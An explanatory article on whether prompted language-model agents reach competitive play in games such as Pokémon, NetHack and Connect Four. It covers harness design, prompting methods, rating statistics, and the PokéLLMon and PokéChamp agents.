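# Language agents in Pokémon, StarCraft and Avalon: does planning by prompting reach competitive play?

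## What language agents are and how their play is measured

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) to read a description of a situation and choose what to do next. Most agents write software or operate websites. Researchers have also had them play games, where an opponent works against them and fixed rules determine the winner.

Much of this work since 2023 has focused on three games. In competitive Pokémon, two players each bring a team of six creatures. Each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to attack or swap in another creature. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map, seeing only the areas near their own units. Avalon is a party game with secret roles, in which a loyal majority and a hidden minority debate and vote on who goes on missions.

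General-purpose language models have been trained on a great deal of writing about these games, from move lists to strategy guides, though their developers did not set out to make them good players. Researchers want to know whether that knowledge, with the help of prompts, tools and search during play, can replace the enormous number of practice games used to train a specialized player.

### The model and its harness

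A language model can only process and produce text, so it needs other software to play a game. Researchers call this software the harness, or scaffold. On each turn, the harness reads the game's internal data, describes it in text, adds the legal actions and some record of recent turns, and sends all of this to the model. It then looks for an action in the model's reply and carries it out.

Epoch AI's page on *BALROG*, a benchmark of six games, gives examples of how games are described to a model in text. A grid world becomes sentences about a key two steps ahead or a closed door to the north, and each legal action comes with a short description. The benchmark's paper, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), defines an agent as a model together with a prompting strategy. The benchmark's harness shows the model its last 16 observations. If the model names an action that does not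 exist, the harness reports the error and plays a default move so the game can continue.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, sort the differences between such systems into five categories: how the system represents the state of the game, which tools it offers (such as a route finder), what it remembers, what feedback it returns, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model for the task. Prompting-based planning can use all of these except fine-tuning, because it tries to improve the model's choices during play without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training.

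A score therefore measures the model and its harness together, and the harness's contribution can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to write. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same effort setting. At the low-effort setting, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

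An agent's score also depends on the size of the actions it can choose from. NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game with permanent death and more than 50 levels, which are randomly generated for each game. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models either the game's elementary commands, such as a single step, or 78 ready-made code routines for jobs like exploring a level or fighting a monster. With the routines, average progress through the game rose from 0.69% to 1.98% and the cost of an episode fell by 86%. Part of that gain comes from leaving the model less to plan, since the routines handle the walking and fighting. Many results in this field are open to the same doubt, because a harness can raise a score either by helping the model think ahead or by doing the thinking in ordinary code.

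### Planning when part of the game is hidden

Planning means choosing a move for its later consequences. A Pokémon player who withdraws a healthy creature often lets the opponent attack unanswered this turn to have the right creature available five turns later. A program can plan by simulating each of its moves, then the replies, then its own next moves, and working back from the results to find the move that leads to the best outcome. In tic-tac-toe, a computer can follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game, so minimax search, which assumes the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, plays perfectly.

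Lookahead of this kind has to start from a known position, but a player facing hidden information doesn't know the exact position. Suppose Ann's opponent in a Pokémon battle has one creature that Ann has not seen, and she is sure that it is either a Grass type or a Water type. The true state is the complete description of the game, including that creature. Ann's observation is what she has seen: her own team, the battle so far and whatever the opponent has revealed. Her information set is the set of true states that fit this observation, here just two. Her belief is the probability she assigns to each of them. It might start at 50–50 and shift towards Grass if the opponent's other creatures are ones that players usually pair with a Grass type.

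Now give Ann three moves, with invented chances of winning the battle after each.

| Move | If it is Grass | If it is Water | Belief 50–50 | Belief 80% Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire attack | 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% |
| Electric attack | 20% | 90% | 55% | 34% |
| Cautious switch | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the two states are equally likely, Ann should switch, even though switching isn't the best move in either one. A program that looked ahead from each state separately and then took a vote would never choose to switch. Ann has to pick one move for the whole information set, and how good that move is depends on her belief about which state she is in, so she needs a way to form that belief.

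Real battles have far more possible states. *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) cites an estimate of $10^{354}$ for the first turn alone. The opponent also has to guess Ann's hidden creatures, so the replies a search should expect depend on what the opponent believes, and every move Ann makes reveals some information.

When players choose at the same moment, the best plan may also be to randomize. In rock-paper-scissors any fixed choice loses to someone who anticipates it, while playing each option a third of the time gives an opponent nothing to exploit. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Write $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for the first player's expected result when she follows strategy $\mu$ and her opponent follows $\nu$. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$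 satisfies

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} V^{\mu,\nu} \;=\; V^{\mu^*,\nu^*} \;=\; \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} V^{\mu,\nu}.$$

An equilibrium strategy thus secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. A player who spots a weak opponent's habits can do better by exploiting them. The theorem does not apply to Avalon, which has five or more players on secret teams who talk to one another.

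### General methods of prompting

Most general methods for improving a model's reasoning without retraining it date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers designed them largely for puzzles, question answering and simple interactive tasks, and developers then used them in the game agents.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so the answer can build on partial results. Current reasoning models do this without being prompted to.

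Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most frequent answer. It works when incorrect chains lead to different answers while correct chains lead to the same one. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the method selects the wrong answer.

ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions in an environment and feeds the environment's response back into the prompt, so the model can revise its plan after a move fails. Most game agents use some version of this loop.

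In reflection, the harness prompts the model to write down what went wrong in one attempt, then adds that note to the prompt for the next, without changing the model's weights. The best-known version of this method is Reflexion.

Tree of thoughts has the model propose several partial lines of reasoning, rate them, extend the promising ones and back out of dead ends. It resembles lookahead in a game, except that the branches are the model's own thoughts rather than states of a shared game, as Rada and Lisý (2026) point out in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. Nothing outside the model checks whether an imagined move is legal.

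All of these methods are harder to use well against an opponent. Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* that, in earlier work, neither chain-of-thought nor tree of thoughts helped consistently on GTBench, a collection of ten strategic games. Rada and Lisý describe a particular problem with reflection, which is that the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, so it is hard to tell which move was bad. When they applied a memory method of this family to board games unchanged, it hardly worked, and they had to add a step in which the model comments on each move after the game.

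### Tic-tac-toe and NetHack, 2024 to 2026

Two players who make no mistakes at tic-tac-toe always draw. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model (LLM) Performance for Game Playing via Tic-Tac-Toe*, Topsakal and Harper (2024) had seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, play one another and themselves. In 490 games, the prompt listed the earlier moves as coordinates. Only 26 of these games ended in a draw. The software cancelled 101 because of invalid moves, and the other 363 had a winner, so the loser in each had made a mistake. In another 490 games, the prompt drew the board with letters and dots, and the software cancelled 332.

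Cancelled games reflect trouble reading the board or following the format rather than bad planning. The follow-up by Topsakal and colleagues measures planning more directly by counting missed wins and missed blocks, where a single move would have won the game or prevented an immediate loss. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in the test, missed wins came to 9% of its valid tic-tac-toe moves under the coordinate prompt and missed blocks to 20%. It missed blocks more often, and unlike wins, they require imagining the opponent's reply.

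*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes NetPlay, an agent in which GPT-4 picks from a menu of prepared skills. NetPlay averaged a score of 285 over 20 games. Autoascend, a hand-written bot that won a 2021 NetHack competition, averaged 11,342 over 100 games. In the same paper, a small program that chose among NetPlay's skills using seven fixed rules, such as fighting any hostile monster nearby and healing when health fell below 60%, averaged 250. The 35-point gap between it and NetPlay is well within the noise, so GPT-4 added little or nothing to what the skills could do under fixed rules.

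Missing knowledge does not explain this well. When Jeurissen and colleagues gave the agent written advice, partly taken from autoascend's strategy, its average score rose only to 405 over ten games. Paglieri and colleagues found that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it said rotten food was very dangerous when asked. They called this the knowing-doing gap. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached 1.5% on their progress scale. Karten, Nguyen and Jin cited both the tic-tac-toe results and NetPlay's defeat when they argued that language models need external planning machinery.

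The tic-tac-toe part of that argument no longer holds for the best models. In August 2026, Rada and Lisý reported that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight GLM-5.2 played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly and made no errors in Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. Smaller models still made mistakes, with GPT-5 nano erring on 12% of the tic-tac-toe moves where an error was possible.

The results were very different in Connect Four, a larger game. The three frontier models won all ten of their games against a player that moved at random, but lost all ten against a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by playing out many sampled continuations. The models made about ten moves on average before losing to the program, which had only the rules and a budget of 5,000 simulations. These results show that skill at a small game had not carried over to a game that needs deeper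 lookahead. They date from mid-2026, and GPT-5.4 is already a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, so they do not set an upper limit on how well language models can play.

Language agents have made much progress in NetHack but have not won. The BALROG scale converts the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level reached into the share of human games that were won from that point. The agent in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can write code and search a complete log of its own play. Its best single run reached 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best game published before it. When it played the same dungeon five times and kept its log between games, its best game reached 40.8%. These are all best cases, and typical games go worse. The percentages also can't be converted into the in-game scores of 2024, so it is unclear whether a language agent would now beat autoascend.

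### Win rates, ratings and chance

The simplest measure of strength is the win rate, the share of games won. It can't be interpreted without knowing the opponent. GPT-5.4, for example, won 100% or 0% of its Connect Four games, depending on the opponent.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put players who have never met on one scale. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, the expected score of A, which is the chance of winning when draws do not occur, is

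$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give player A an expected score $E_A$ of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. After each game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the change. With $K = 32$, beating a player rated 200 points higher earns about 24 points, and beating one rated 200 points lower earns about 8. The last few games always weigh heavily in such a rating, so it fluctuates even if the player's skill never changes.

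Pokémon Showdown, the online simulator on which people play competitive Pokémon, also publishes GXE, a player's estimated chance of beating a random opponent from the rated pool. GXE is easier to interpret than Elo, since 70% means an expected seven wins in ten, but it depends on who is in the pool. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues plot GXE separately for language agents and for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from the rewards of their own play. A GXE from one plot therefore doesn't show how an agent would do against agents from the other.

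They judged Showdown's Elo too noisy for their own leaderboard and chose a Bradley–Terry model as the main measure. The model relates differences in strength to the chance of winning with the same kind of curve as Elo, but it fits all the agents' strengths at once to the whole record of games. This suits programs that do not change between matches. The model also provides an estimate of the uncertainty in those strengths.

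Uncertainty is the weak point of many results with language agents, because games are slow and every move costs money. Take an agent that wins 12 games out of 20. The observed rate is $\hat p = 0.6$, and a standard way to find the range of true win rates compatible with it is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

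where $n$ is the number of games and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $n = 20$ it runs from 39% to 78%. In Elo terms the agent could be about 80 points weaker than its opponent or about 220 points stronger. Sixty wins in a hundred narrow the range to between 50% and 69%, which only just rules out an even match. The ten straight defeats at Connect Four, by the same method, are compatible with a true win rate of up to 28%.

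The calculation also assumes that the games are independent and that nobody chose the sample after seeing the results. A team that tries several prompts over 20 games each and reports only the best one will overstate its agent's strength, and the interval will not account for this selection.

### Four meanings of "competitive"

Papers on game agents often call their play competitive or expert-level, and they have quite different standards in mind.

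The lowest standard is beating scripted bots, programs that follow fixed rules, such as the computer opponents that come with StarCraft II. Scripted bots vary widely in strength. In NetHack, the seven-rule program and autoascend are both scripted bots, yet one scored 45 times as high as the other.

A higher standard is matching the average player on a ladder, an online ranking that pairs people of similar rating. This pairing pushes nearly everyone's win rate towards 50%, from beginners to champions, so a win rate near 50% doesn't show that an agent meets the standard. Better evidence is the rating at which the agent settles, or a GXE of about 50%.

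Reaching the top tenth of a ladder is harder still. For Showdown's most popular format, Karten, Nguyen and Jin equate Elo ratings of 1300 to 1500 with the top 30% to 10% of players, so the top tenth starts near 1500. By the formula above, a player rated 1500 should beat one rated 1300 about three times in four.

The highest standard is matching professionals or, in games with few professionals, the top-ranked players on the ladder. This standard requires a different kind of evidence, because strong players study an opponent and repeat whatever beat it last time. A program may win its first games against them because its play is unfamiliar, then lose the rest.

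This scale fits Avalon only loosely because players win or lose as a team, so an agent's record depends on its partners as much as on its opponents.

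## PokéLLMon: feedback, a rule database and repeated sampling

Hu, Huang and Liu (2024), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented PokéLLMon, an agent that plays competitive Pokémon by prompting GPT-4. They called it the first language agent to reach "human parity" in a tactical battle game. Its harness gives the model better information on each turn and samples several answers before acting, but does not search through future moves.

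### How a Pokémon battle works

Each player keeps one of their six creatures, called Pokémon, on the field at a time. Attacks reduce a creature's hit points, and a creature with none left faints and can no longer fight. A player loses when all six of their creatures have fainted.

An attack's damage depends heavily on types. Every attack has one of 18 types, such as Fire, Water or Grass, and every creature has one or two. Of the 324 pairings of an attack type with a defending type, 51 double the damage, 61 halve it and 8 cancel it. A Fire attack does double damage to a Grass type, for example. If the defender has two types, the game multiplies their effects.

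On each turn, a player can use one of the active creature's four moves or switch to another creature, for at most nine options. Some moves do damage, while others heal, poison the opponent or strengthen the user's later attacks. Switching uses up the turn, and because both players choose at once, the incoming creature takes whatever attack the opponent has chosen. Switching helps mainly when the incoming creature's type resists that attack. After a creature faints, its owner brings in a replacement without losing a turn.

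Chance matters too, because attacks can miss and their damage varies. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts the GXE of the best players between 74% and 90%, so even they would lose at least one game in ten to randomly chosen opponents.

A player starts without knowing most of the opponent's team. There are more than 1,000 species, and even after a creature appears, its moves, held item and ability (a passive effect, such as immunity to one kind of attack) stay hidden until they affect the battle. Strong players infer this hidden information and also try to predict the opponent's next choice. Grigsby and colleagues consider such prediction the key skill at high levels. For example, a powerful attack may be safe only on a turn when the opponent is about to switch creatures.

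### Pokémon Showdown

Most of this research takes place on Pokémon Showdown, a free fan-made website that has simulated these battles since 2011. Thousands of people play there every day. The site reproduces the rules of each generation of the commercial games and runs a separate ladder for each format. In the OverUsed format, players build their own teams from a list that excludes the most powerful creatures. In random battles, the site gives each player a random team, so players don't need to know how to build one.

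Programs can play on the site's server like anyone else, or researchers can run a copy of the server on their own machines. According to Pokémon Showdown's *How the ladder works*, every player starts at an Elo rating of 1000, the lowest possible.

### How PokéLLMon chooses a move

PokéLLMon's harness converts the server's messages into text with four parts: the agent's own team, the known details of the opponent's team, field conditions such as the weather, and a log of recent turns.

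Hu and colleagues first tested the models with this description alone, against a scripted bot from poke-env, a software library for Pokémon programs. The bot weighs type matchups, the power of moves and the creatures' statistics. GPT-4 won 26% of 100 games. GPT-3.5 won 4% and Llama 2 won 8%, both less than the 10% won by a program that always used its most powerful move.

The models often got type matchups wrong. When the researchers tested them on all 324 pairings, GPT-4 answered 262 correctly (81%) by the counts in the paper's table, although the text gives 84%. It recognized only 32 of the 61 pairings that halve the damage. GPT-3.5 got 64 right, fewer than the 204 it would have got by answering "normal damage" every time. A single turn can involve dozens of these comparisons, so even GPT-4's error rate was enough to spoil many decisions.

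The researchers then added three things to the harness.

The first was feedback after each turn. The harness reports how many hit points each side lost, whether the attack was strong, weak or useless against its target, who moved first (a clue to the opponent's speed), and any other effects of the moves. Hu and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning, in which text replaces a numerical reward.

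Feedback arrives only after a mistake, and a single mistake can lose a creature. PokéLLMon therefore adds retrieval, which looks up facts before the model chooses an action. The harness writes out which types each creature is strong and weak against, and adds descriptions of moves and abilities from a database modeled on the Pokédex, the games' encyclopedia.

Finally, they used self-consistency, with a vote over three sampled actions on each turn.

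This invented turn, based on a mistake the researchers recorded, shows how the parts work together. The agent's Kingler, a Water type, faces Toxicroak, a Poison and Fighting type. On the previous turn, Kingler used Crabhammer, a Water attack. The description lists Kingler's moves and the agent's other creatures, including Espeon, a Psychic type. Crabhammer looks like a good choice because Water attacks do normal damage to Poison and Fighting types.

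The feedback adds that Crabhammer had no effect and that Toxicroak used the turn to raise its attack. The database shows that Toxicroak's ability, Dry Skin, cancels damage from Water attacks such as Crabhammer, and that Toxicroak is weak to Psychic attacks. The harness samples three replies to this prompt. Two switch to Espeon and one tries a different attack with Kingler, so the harness sends the switch to the server. In the battle the researchers recorded, the agent had no feedback, kept using Crabhammer while Toxicroak tripled its attack, and lost.

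### What each part added

Hu and colleagues measured the additions one after another in games against the same bot.

| Version of the agent | Wins in 100 games |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the text description | 26 |
| With feedback | 36 |
| With feedback and descriptions of moves and abilities | 40 |
| With feedback and type relationships | 55 |
| With feedback and both kinds of facts | 58 |
| The same, with chain-of-thought | 54 |
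| The same, with tree of thoughts | 60 |
| The same, with a vote over three samples | 64 |

With 100 games per version, two win rates near 50% have to differ by about 14 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. The only step in the table that large is the rise from 36 to 55 wins when the harness wrote out the type relationships. The six wins gained with voting and the four lost with chain-of-thought could easily be luck. Feedback alone probably helped, but its gain of ten wins is too small to confirm that.

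Most of the clear improvement therefore came from looking up a chart, which ordinary code does perfectly and GPT-4 did not. The bot has the same chart built in, and a copy of the bot would win about half its games against the original. The full agent did somewhat better, with 64 wins and a 95% interval of 54% to 73% for its true win rate, so GPT-4 added something beyond the chart, though perhaps not much.

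*Porimon* (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, also points to the value of exact facts. It rebuilt the PokéLLMon design around a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and played 500 battles for each pairing of agents. The researchers turned the model's reasoning off to save money, so the results are only weak evidence of what current models can do at full strength. The rebuilt agent beat a rule-based player, with an estimated win rate of at least 62%. It also did better when its log covered ten turns instead of five, which is some evidence that the record of earlier turns helps.

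Their own agent, Porimon, also receives details of abilities and held items, and a calculator maintained by the Pokémon community gives it the exact range of damage each available attack would do. It beat the rebuilt PokéLLMon, but its estimated advantage corresponds to winning only about 55% of games. Zhuo and colleagues detected no loss of strength when they removed the information that PokéLLMon also retrieves and kept only their additions. The calculator already accounts for types, so the separate type notes may have been unnecessary.

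### Learning that ends with the battle

The term "in-context reinforcement learning" can be misleading, because PokéLLMon's weights never change. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates a program's weights, and those changes carry over to later games. PokéLLMon's feedback is text in the prompt, and it disappears when the battle ends. An agent that learns about Dry Skin from a mistake in one battle can make the same mistake in the next, unless the database prevents it.

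Porimon's designers tried to carry lessons from one battle to the next without training the model. After each battle, the model writes a summary, some tactical lessons and a rating of how much each creature mattered. Once the memory holds ten battles, the harness finds the three whose teams most resemble the current ones and adds their lessons to the prompt. The versions with this memory did slightly better than the version without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Zhuo and colleagues point out that their harness selects memories by similarity alone, regardless of whether the lessons are useful.

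### Chain-of-thought and panic switching

Chain-of-thought changed the agent's behavior more clearly than its win rate. It raised the share of turns on which the agent switched creatures from 17% to 26%, and the share of switches that came directly after another switch from 6% to 11%. These percentages are based on nearly 2,000 turns per version, so they are more reliable than a win-rate difference of four games in a hundred.

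Hu and colleagues named the pattern panic switching. In one battle, the agent faced a powerful creature and switched creatures three turns in a row. The opponent used those turns to quadruple its creature's attack, then defeated the agent's whole team.

The model's written reasoning suggests how this happens. In one example, it wrote that the opposing Drapion had raised its attack, that its own Doublade was slower and would probably faint, and that it should therefore bring in Entei. Each step is reasonable, but the threat remains on the next turn, often stronger, and the same reasoning then leads to another switch. The agent has no lasting plan that commits it to attacking with the creature it just brought in. Hu and colleagues compare this to people overthinking under stress, but a simpler explanation is that a model is more likely to choose an escape after writing a paragraph about danger.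 Researchers have since seen similar behavior in newer models.

Voting had nearly the opposite effect. The agent switched on 16% of turns, about as often as when it answered directly, but only 2% of its switches followed another switch. The vote compares three answers for the same turn and doesn't check them against the previous turn. It probably helps by filtering out occasional odd answers, and a second switch in a row is often one of those.

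### The claim of human parity

The claim that PokéLLMon reached human parity rests on two results. It won 51 of 105 ladder games (49%) in eighth-generation random battles on January 25 and 26, 2024. It also won 28 of 50 games (56%) against one invited player with over 15 years of experience, whom the researchers describe as average.

Neither sample is large, so the true win rate is uncertain. Its 95% range is 39% to 58% on the ladder and 42% to 69% against the invited player. More games against that player would have narrowed the second range, but the comparison would still be with one person, whose rating the paper does not give.

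A more basic problem with the ladder result is that matchmaking pulls players' records towards 50%. Grigsby and colleagues raise this objection to PokéLLMon and note that Hu and colleagues did not report the ratings that correct for it. The operators of Pokémon Showdown also warn against estimating skill from wins and losses.

Scripted bots have similar records. The bot that Hu and colleagues used for testing won about 40% of its 254 ladder games, and the difference from PokéLLMon's 49% could be due to chance. Grigsby and colleagues later entered poke-env's scripted player on several ladders. In ninth-generation random battles it won 28 games and lost 32, close to PokéLLMon's record, even though opponents correctly accused it of being a bot. They add that its low rating matched it with the weakest players, so it was weaker than its record suggests.

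The format also favored the agent. Random battles remove team design and attract more casual players. In first-generation OverUsed, where battles are long and most players are devoted to that old game, the same scripted player won only 16 of 75 games. Grigsby and colleagues tried PokéLLMon with GPT-4o in the first four generations, where it also did much worse, and they judged it uncompetitive. Karten and colleagues later used it as a baseline for PokéChamp too.

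For comparison, *Winning at Pokémon Random Battles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024), a thesis from the same month as PokéLLMon, describes an agent that combined tree search with a network trained on games against itself. The thesis reports that the agent peaked at eighth place on the fourth-generation random-battle ladder, with an Elo rating of 1693. A peak rating overstates a player's usual strength, and the two agents played on different ladders, but a rating does show roughly where an agent stands among human players. On the published evidence, PokéLLMon could beat a simple scripted bot and compete with some human players, but it is unknown whether it was as good as the average ladder player.

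PokéLLMon did much worse against opponents who used attrition, a slow strategy built on strong defenses and repeated healing. It won 3 of its 16 ladder games against them, compared with 48 of the other 89. The healing move Recover restores half of a creature's hit points, so an attacker that removes less than half each turn makes no progress. To win, the attacker has to plan ahead, spending several turns strengthening an attack and then striking hard enough to knock out the creature before it can heal. PokéLLMon instead kept choosing the move with the most immediate benefit. Opponents who use attrition may also be better players, so the strategy may not explain the whole gap, but Karten and colleagues found that PokéChamp also struggled against stalling.

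In some games, PokéLLMon used attrition itself, poisoning an opponent and then healing while the poison drained the opponent's health. This takes several turns but little foresight, since healing is a sensible choice even when each turn is considered alone.

Experienced players could also trick the agent. In one game, its Zygarde had one chance to use a strengthened attack. The opponent sent in Kyurem, a Dragon type and so weak to Dragon attacks, and the agent chose a Dragon attack. That same turn, the opponent switched to Tapu Bulu, which is immune to Dragon attacks, and the attack was wasted. Hu and colleagues give this example but do not say how often this happened. They attribute the mistake to the agent choosing based only on the current state, whereas an experienced player would also have considered the opponent's next move.

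## PokéChamp: a language model inside minimax search

In March 2025, Karten and colleagues at Princeton University presented PokéChamp, an agent with the lookahead that PokéLLMon lacked. Its harness runs minimax search, a method long used in chess programs, and calls a language model to propose moves, predict the opponent's replies and score the resulting positions. The researchers did not train the model on Pokémon, but the harness uses statistics from human games.

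### How minimax search works

Minimax search builds a tree of possible futures. It starts from the current position, tries possible moves and the opponent's replies, then repeats this from each new position. At the end of the game, or at a fixed depth, it gives each position a score, such as the chance of winning from there. It then works backwards, giving each of its own moves the score that follows the opponent's most damaging reply, and picks the move with the highest score.

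Suppose a player can choose move X or move Y, while the opponent can keep its creature in or switch to another. The chances of winning in this example are invented.

| Move | If the opponent stays | If the opponent switches | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Y | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Minimax picks Y. In a deeper search, each of the four percentages would itself come from repeating the procedure one turn further on.

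The tree quickly grows too large to search in full. With nine options for each player, one turn has 81 combinations, two turns have 6,561 and three have more than half a million. Chance multiplies these further, since a single attack can do up to 32 different amounts of damage (Mariglia, 2025). An earlier version of the Pokémon search program described in *Foul Play* (Mariglia, 2025) tried every branch and could hardly search beyond five turns without running out of time.

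A practical program therefore has to skip most moves and stop after a few turns, so it must score unfinished battles. In chess, adding up the value of the pieces gives a decent first estimate. According to *Stockfish for RBY*, a post by the developer of a Pokémon search toolkit, a chess program that scores positions this way beats most amateurs. Pokémon is harder to score because a Pokémon's value depends on which opponents it still has to face. The developer of a hobby bot reported in Game Developer that a minimax search one turn deep played about as well as a set of rules, or perhaps slightly better. Karten and colleagues expected a language model to be better at scoring battles and deciding which moves to skip, because it was trained on so much text about the game.

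### The three jobs of the language model

PokéChamp repeats one calculation for each turn of its search. Write $W_0(x)$ for the language model's score of a position $x$. The value of $x$ with $j$ turns of lookahead is then

$$W_j(x) = \max_{a}\,\min_{b}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,W_{j-1}(x')\,\right].$$

Here $a$ is the agent's move, $b$ is the opponent's, and $x'$ is what the agent will know at the start of the next turn. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance events, such as whether an attack hits. A search $k$ turns deep plays the move $a$ that gives the maximum in $W_k$ for the current position. It first scores the last positions using $W_0$. Then, for each turn, working backward, it averages over chance, takes the opponent's most damaging reply, and takes the agent's best move. A search to the end of the battle would use the actual result in place of $W_0$.

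The model's first job is to propose a few moves to search. Its prompt describes the battle, the last several turns and the legal actions. It also includes an overall plan, which the model wrote after seeing both teams, and a calculation of how many turns each attack would need to knock out its target. The harness then adds the best attack according to that calculation and the switch that a scripted bot called Abyssal would make. These give the search a sensible attack and switch even if the model suggests nothing useful.

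To predict the opponent, the harness uses a similar prompt, written from the opponent's side, to get a list of likely replies from the model. Replies that the model overlooks never enter the tree, so the worst case the search protects the agent against is the most damaging reply on that list.

The model scores each position at the depth limit. Under the prompt's criteria, effective attacks, surviving creatures and the chance of winning raise the score. A slower active creature, strong opposing attacks and the number and strength of the opponent's remaining creatures lower it. Excessive switching, which made PokéLLMon lose games when it used chain-of-thought, also lowers the score.

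Skipping moves makes the search much smaller. If the model lists three moves and three replies on each turn, two turns produce 81 positions instead of 6,561. But scoring 81 positions with a language model is still slow, which became a problem on the ladder.

### Hidden statistics and turns to a knockout

To simulate a turn, the harness needs facts that the opponent has not revealed. In recent generations, both players see the opponent's six species before the battle starts, as Grigsby and colleagues explain. The moves, held items and exact statistics remain hidden. Two creatures of the same species can differ in attack, defense and speed because players divide a limited number of training points among these statistics when building a team.

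PokéChamp fills the gaps with usage statistics from Pokémon Showdown, which record how often players give a species each move, item or division of points. The language model also estimates the opponent's attack and defense from what has happened so far in the battle. The harness puts these estimates into the game's damage formula:

$$\text{Damage} = \left(\frac{1}{50}\left(\frac{2}{5}\cdot\text{Level}+2\right)\cdot\text{Power}\cdot\frac{A}{D}+2\right)\cdot M.$$

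$A$ is the attacker's attack statistic, $D$ is the defender's defense, and Power is a property of the move. $M$ is the product of the remaining multipliers, including 1.5 if the move has the same type as its user, the multiplier from the type chart, 1.5 for a critical hit, and a random factor between 0.85 and 1.

Hidden statistics can determine whether a creature survives an attack. In an invented example, a level-100 creature with an attack of 300 uses a move of power 90 that matches its own type and does double damage to the target's type. If the target's defense is 200, the move does between about 294 and 346 damage, depending on the random factor. If its defense is 300, the move does between about 198 and 233. A target with 290 hit points would therefore faint at once with a defense of 200 but survive to attack again with a defense of 300.

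The harness uses the expected damage to calculate how many turns each of either side's attacks would need for a knockout. Karten and colleagues call this the one-step lookahead and note that human players on Showdown commonly use the same information.

One prompt in the PokéChamp paper compares Dragapult, a creature on the agent's bench, with the opponent's Primarina, so the model doesn't have to work out the matchup itself. Dragapult moves first, but its best attacks would take five turns to knock out Primarina, while Primarina could knock it out in two. The prompt lists Dragon Darts, a Dragon attack, at 161 turns, which effectively means never, because Primarina is part Fairy type and immune to Dragon attacks. The prompt then repeats the comparison for Terastallization, a ninth-generation rule that lets each player change one creature's type once per battle. If Primarina changes type, Dragon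 Darts would take only three turns to knock it out.

To save computation, the simulator replaces chance events with their expected values. An attack that removes 100 hit points but misses three times in ten would count as removing 70. Against a creature with 90 hit points left, the real attack either knocks it out or does nothing, but the simulated attack leaves it with 20, which can't happen in the game. Mariglia's program avoids this by giving a hit and a miss separate branches, weighted by probability. It also groups the possible amounts of damage by whether they cause a knockout, which keeps the number of branches manageable.

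### Results against scripted bots

Karten and colleagues tested PokéChamp mainly in ninth-generation OverUsed (Gen 9 OU), Showdown's most popular format with player-built teams. They used either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. The opponents included Abyssal, which follows rules like those built into the official games, and PokéLLMon running on GPT-4o. They also tested the one-step lookahead without a language model.

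The table shows the percentage of games each agent won against Abyssal. "Same teams" means both players had identical teams and could not use Terastallization. Dynamax is an eighth-generation rule that temporarily makes a creature stronger.

| Agent | Gen 9 OU | Gen 9 OU, same teams | Gen 8 random, no Dynamax | Gen 8 random, Dynamax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp, GPT-4o | 84 | 90 | 70 | 56 |
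| PokéChamp, Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 83 | 64 | 52 |
| Lookahead tool alone | 44 | 56 | 44 | 16 |
| PokéLLMon, GPT-4o | 40 | 60 | 56 | 36 |

Karten and colleagues played at least 25 games for each pairing, and the main Gen 9 OU results are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with exactly 25. Assuming 25 games, PokéChamp with GPT-4o won 84% against Abyssal, with a 95% interval of 65% to 94%, so it was the better player in Gen 9 OU. PokéChamp with Llama won 56%, with an interval of 37% to 73%, so it may have been no better than Abyssal.

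The lookahead tool won 44% of its battles without a language model, slightly more than PokéLLMon won with GPT-4o. The difference is far too small to rank the two, but the similar results suggest that a damage calculator alone performs about as well as GPT-4o with a type chart and feedback. Zhuo and colleagues also name inaccurate damage calculation as a weakness of language agents.

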